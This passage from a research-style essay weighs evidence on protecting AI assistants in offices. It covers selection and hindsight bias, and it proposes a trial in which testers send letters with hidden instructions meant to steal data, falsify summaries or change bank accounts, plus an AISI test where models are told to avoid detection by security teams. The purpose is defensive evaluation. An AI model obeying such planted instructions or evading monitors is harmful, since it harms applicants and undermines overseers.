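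### Cases chosen after failure

Much of the evidence for organisational causes comes from investigations of disasters, such as the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns. Investigators rarely visit units where nothing went wrong, so they cannot tell whether the same faults were equally common there.

Suppose 120 out of 200 offices have a poor system for passing on warnings and 80 have a good one. Six offices with a poor system suffer a breach, as do four with a good one. The breach rate is 5% in both groups, so the reporting system made no difference. But an inquiry into only the ten breached offices would find poor reporting in most of them and might well blame it.

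Large samples do not remove this problem if they include only failures. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* describes an IBM study of 602 organisations, all of which suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Although such a study can estimate the cost of a breach, it cannot show which measures prevent one.

Comparing organisations with strong and weak defences can also be misleading. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners who had already seen someone circumvent an AI system reported more protective measures in their organisations. It is more plausible that organisations add protection after an attack, or look harder for attacks and therefore find more, than that protection attracts attacks.

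Hindsight adds another distortion because an investigator already knows which warning was the important one. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports lessons from a simulated attack on an organisation whose leaders had given low priority to a vulnerability their own security team had found. CISA concluded that the leaders had misjudged the likelihood and impact of an attack. That may be right, but a fair judgement would also depend on how many other warnings they had received at the time, and how many they had set aside without harm. An inquiry could reduce the distortion by giving some of its experts the case files with the outcome removed, mixed with files from organisations that had no incident.

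Hindsight can also make technical measures look better than they are. After a breach, the missing patch seems the obvious remedy, and people forget the dozens of other patches that were waiting that week.

### Which measures count as technical?

The CISA case also shows how hard it is to separate organisational and technical measures. The security team found a technical vulnerability, and the managers left it open. The failure can be counted as organisational because of the managers' decision, or as technical because the vulnerability was not repaired.

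Access controls cause the same difficulty. Software enforces them, but people decide who may open what. Overly broad permissions can last a long time. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in cloud systems run by suppliers. The misconfigured router in the UK test is another example, since AISI's own review missed the mistake. If specialists can overlook an error in a small network they built themselves, a ministry with thousands of devices will surely have some too.

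Sorting measures by how often someone has to act correctly may be more useful than sorting them into organisational and technical. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail takes one decision and an occasional check that nobody has reversed it. Patching has to be done correctly every week, and reviewing drafts hundreds of times a day. Measures that need frequent attention tend to weaken when staff are tired or overworked. A written rule that two offices never share a login may need little attention, even though it is organisational, while a technical alarm is worthless unless someone answers it.

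### A study that could settle more

A fairer test would introduce the measures at different times in similar offices and count how many planted attacks succeed. Suppose 40 housing offices use the same assistant. The technical package stops the assistant from writing to new addresses and limits it to one case file at a time. Under the organisational package, reviewers get more time and a checklist, and a named person in each office can pause the assistant.

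A lottery would divide the offices into four groups of ten. For three months, no office would have either package. One group would then receive the technical package, another the organisational package, a third both and the fourth neither. Six months later, every office would receive any package it lacked. Managers may accept this more readily than a trial that leaves some offices unprotected permanently.

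Throughout the trial, testers would send letters containing harmless hidden instructions, such as one directing the assistant to a file about an invented applicant. Some letters would try to steal data, and others to falsify a summary or change a bank account. The attacks need to vary because the technical package might stop nearly all theft but do nothing about false summaries. Testers should also be free to rewrite letters that fail, as real attackers do.

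To see whether the filter and the reviewer miss the same attacks, the researchers could let some planted letters through even when the filter recognises them. The filter would record each letter it would have stopped, and the reviewer would handle the letter without knowing it had been flagged. The researchers could then count the attacks that only the filter caught, that only the reviewer caught, and that both missed.

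To detect a fall in the success rate from 9% to 4.5% with the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, the trial would need about 480 letters in each group. With ten offices per group, that is 48 letters per office over the six months, and more if letters sent to the same office tend to succeed or fail together. If the trial relied on genuine attacks instead, and each office received ten a year, each group would need almost five years to reach 480, and attacks that nobody noticed would go uncounted.

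The researchers should also record money, staff hours and delays to genuine applicants. If the technical package prevents twice as many attacks but costs four times as much, a small city may sensibly start with the organisational package. The researchers should publish beforehand which measures they count as technical, so that nobody can reclassify the access rules after seeing the results.

AISI could answer the question about staffed monitoring more quickly. Mathur reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and will let models start either outside or inside the network. AISI could also test it with no security staff, with a team that works office hours, and with a team on duty around the clock. It would use the same models in each condition and instruct them to avoid detection. The teams should not know when an attack will begin, and they should also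 have to handle ordinary false alarms, because a team that expects an intruder will watch more closely than usual.
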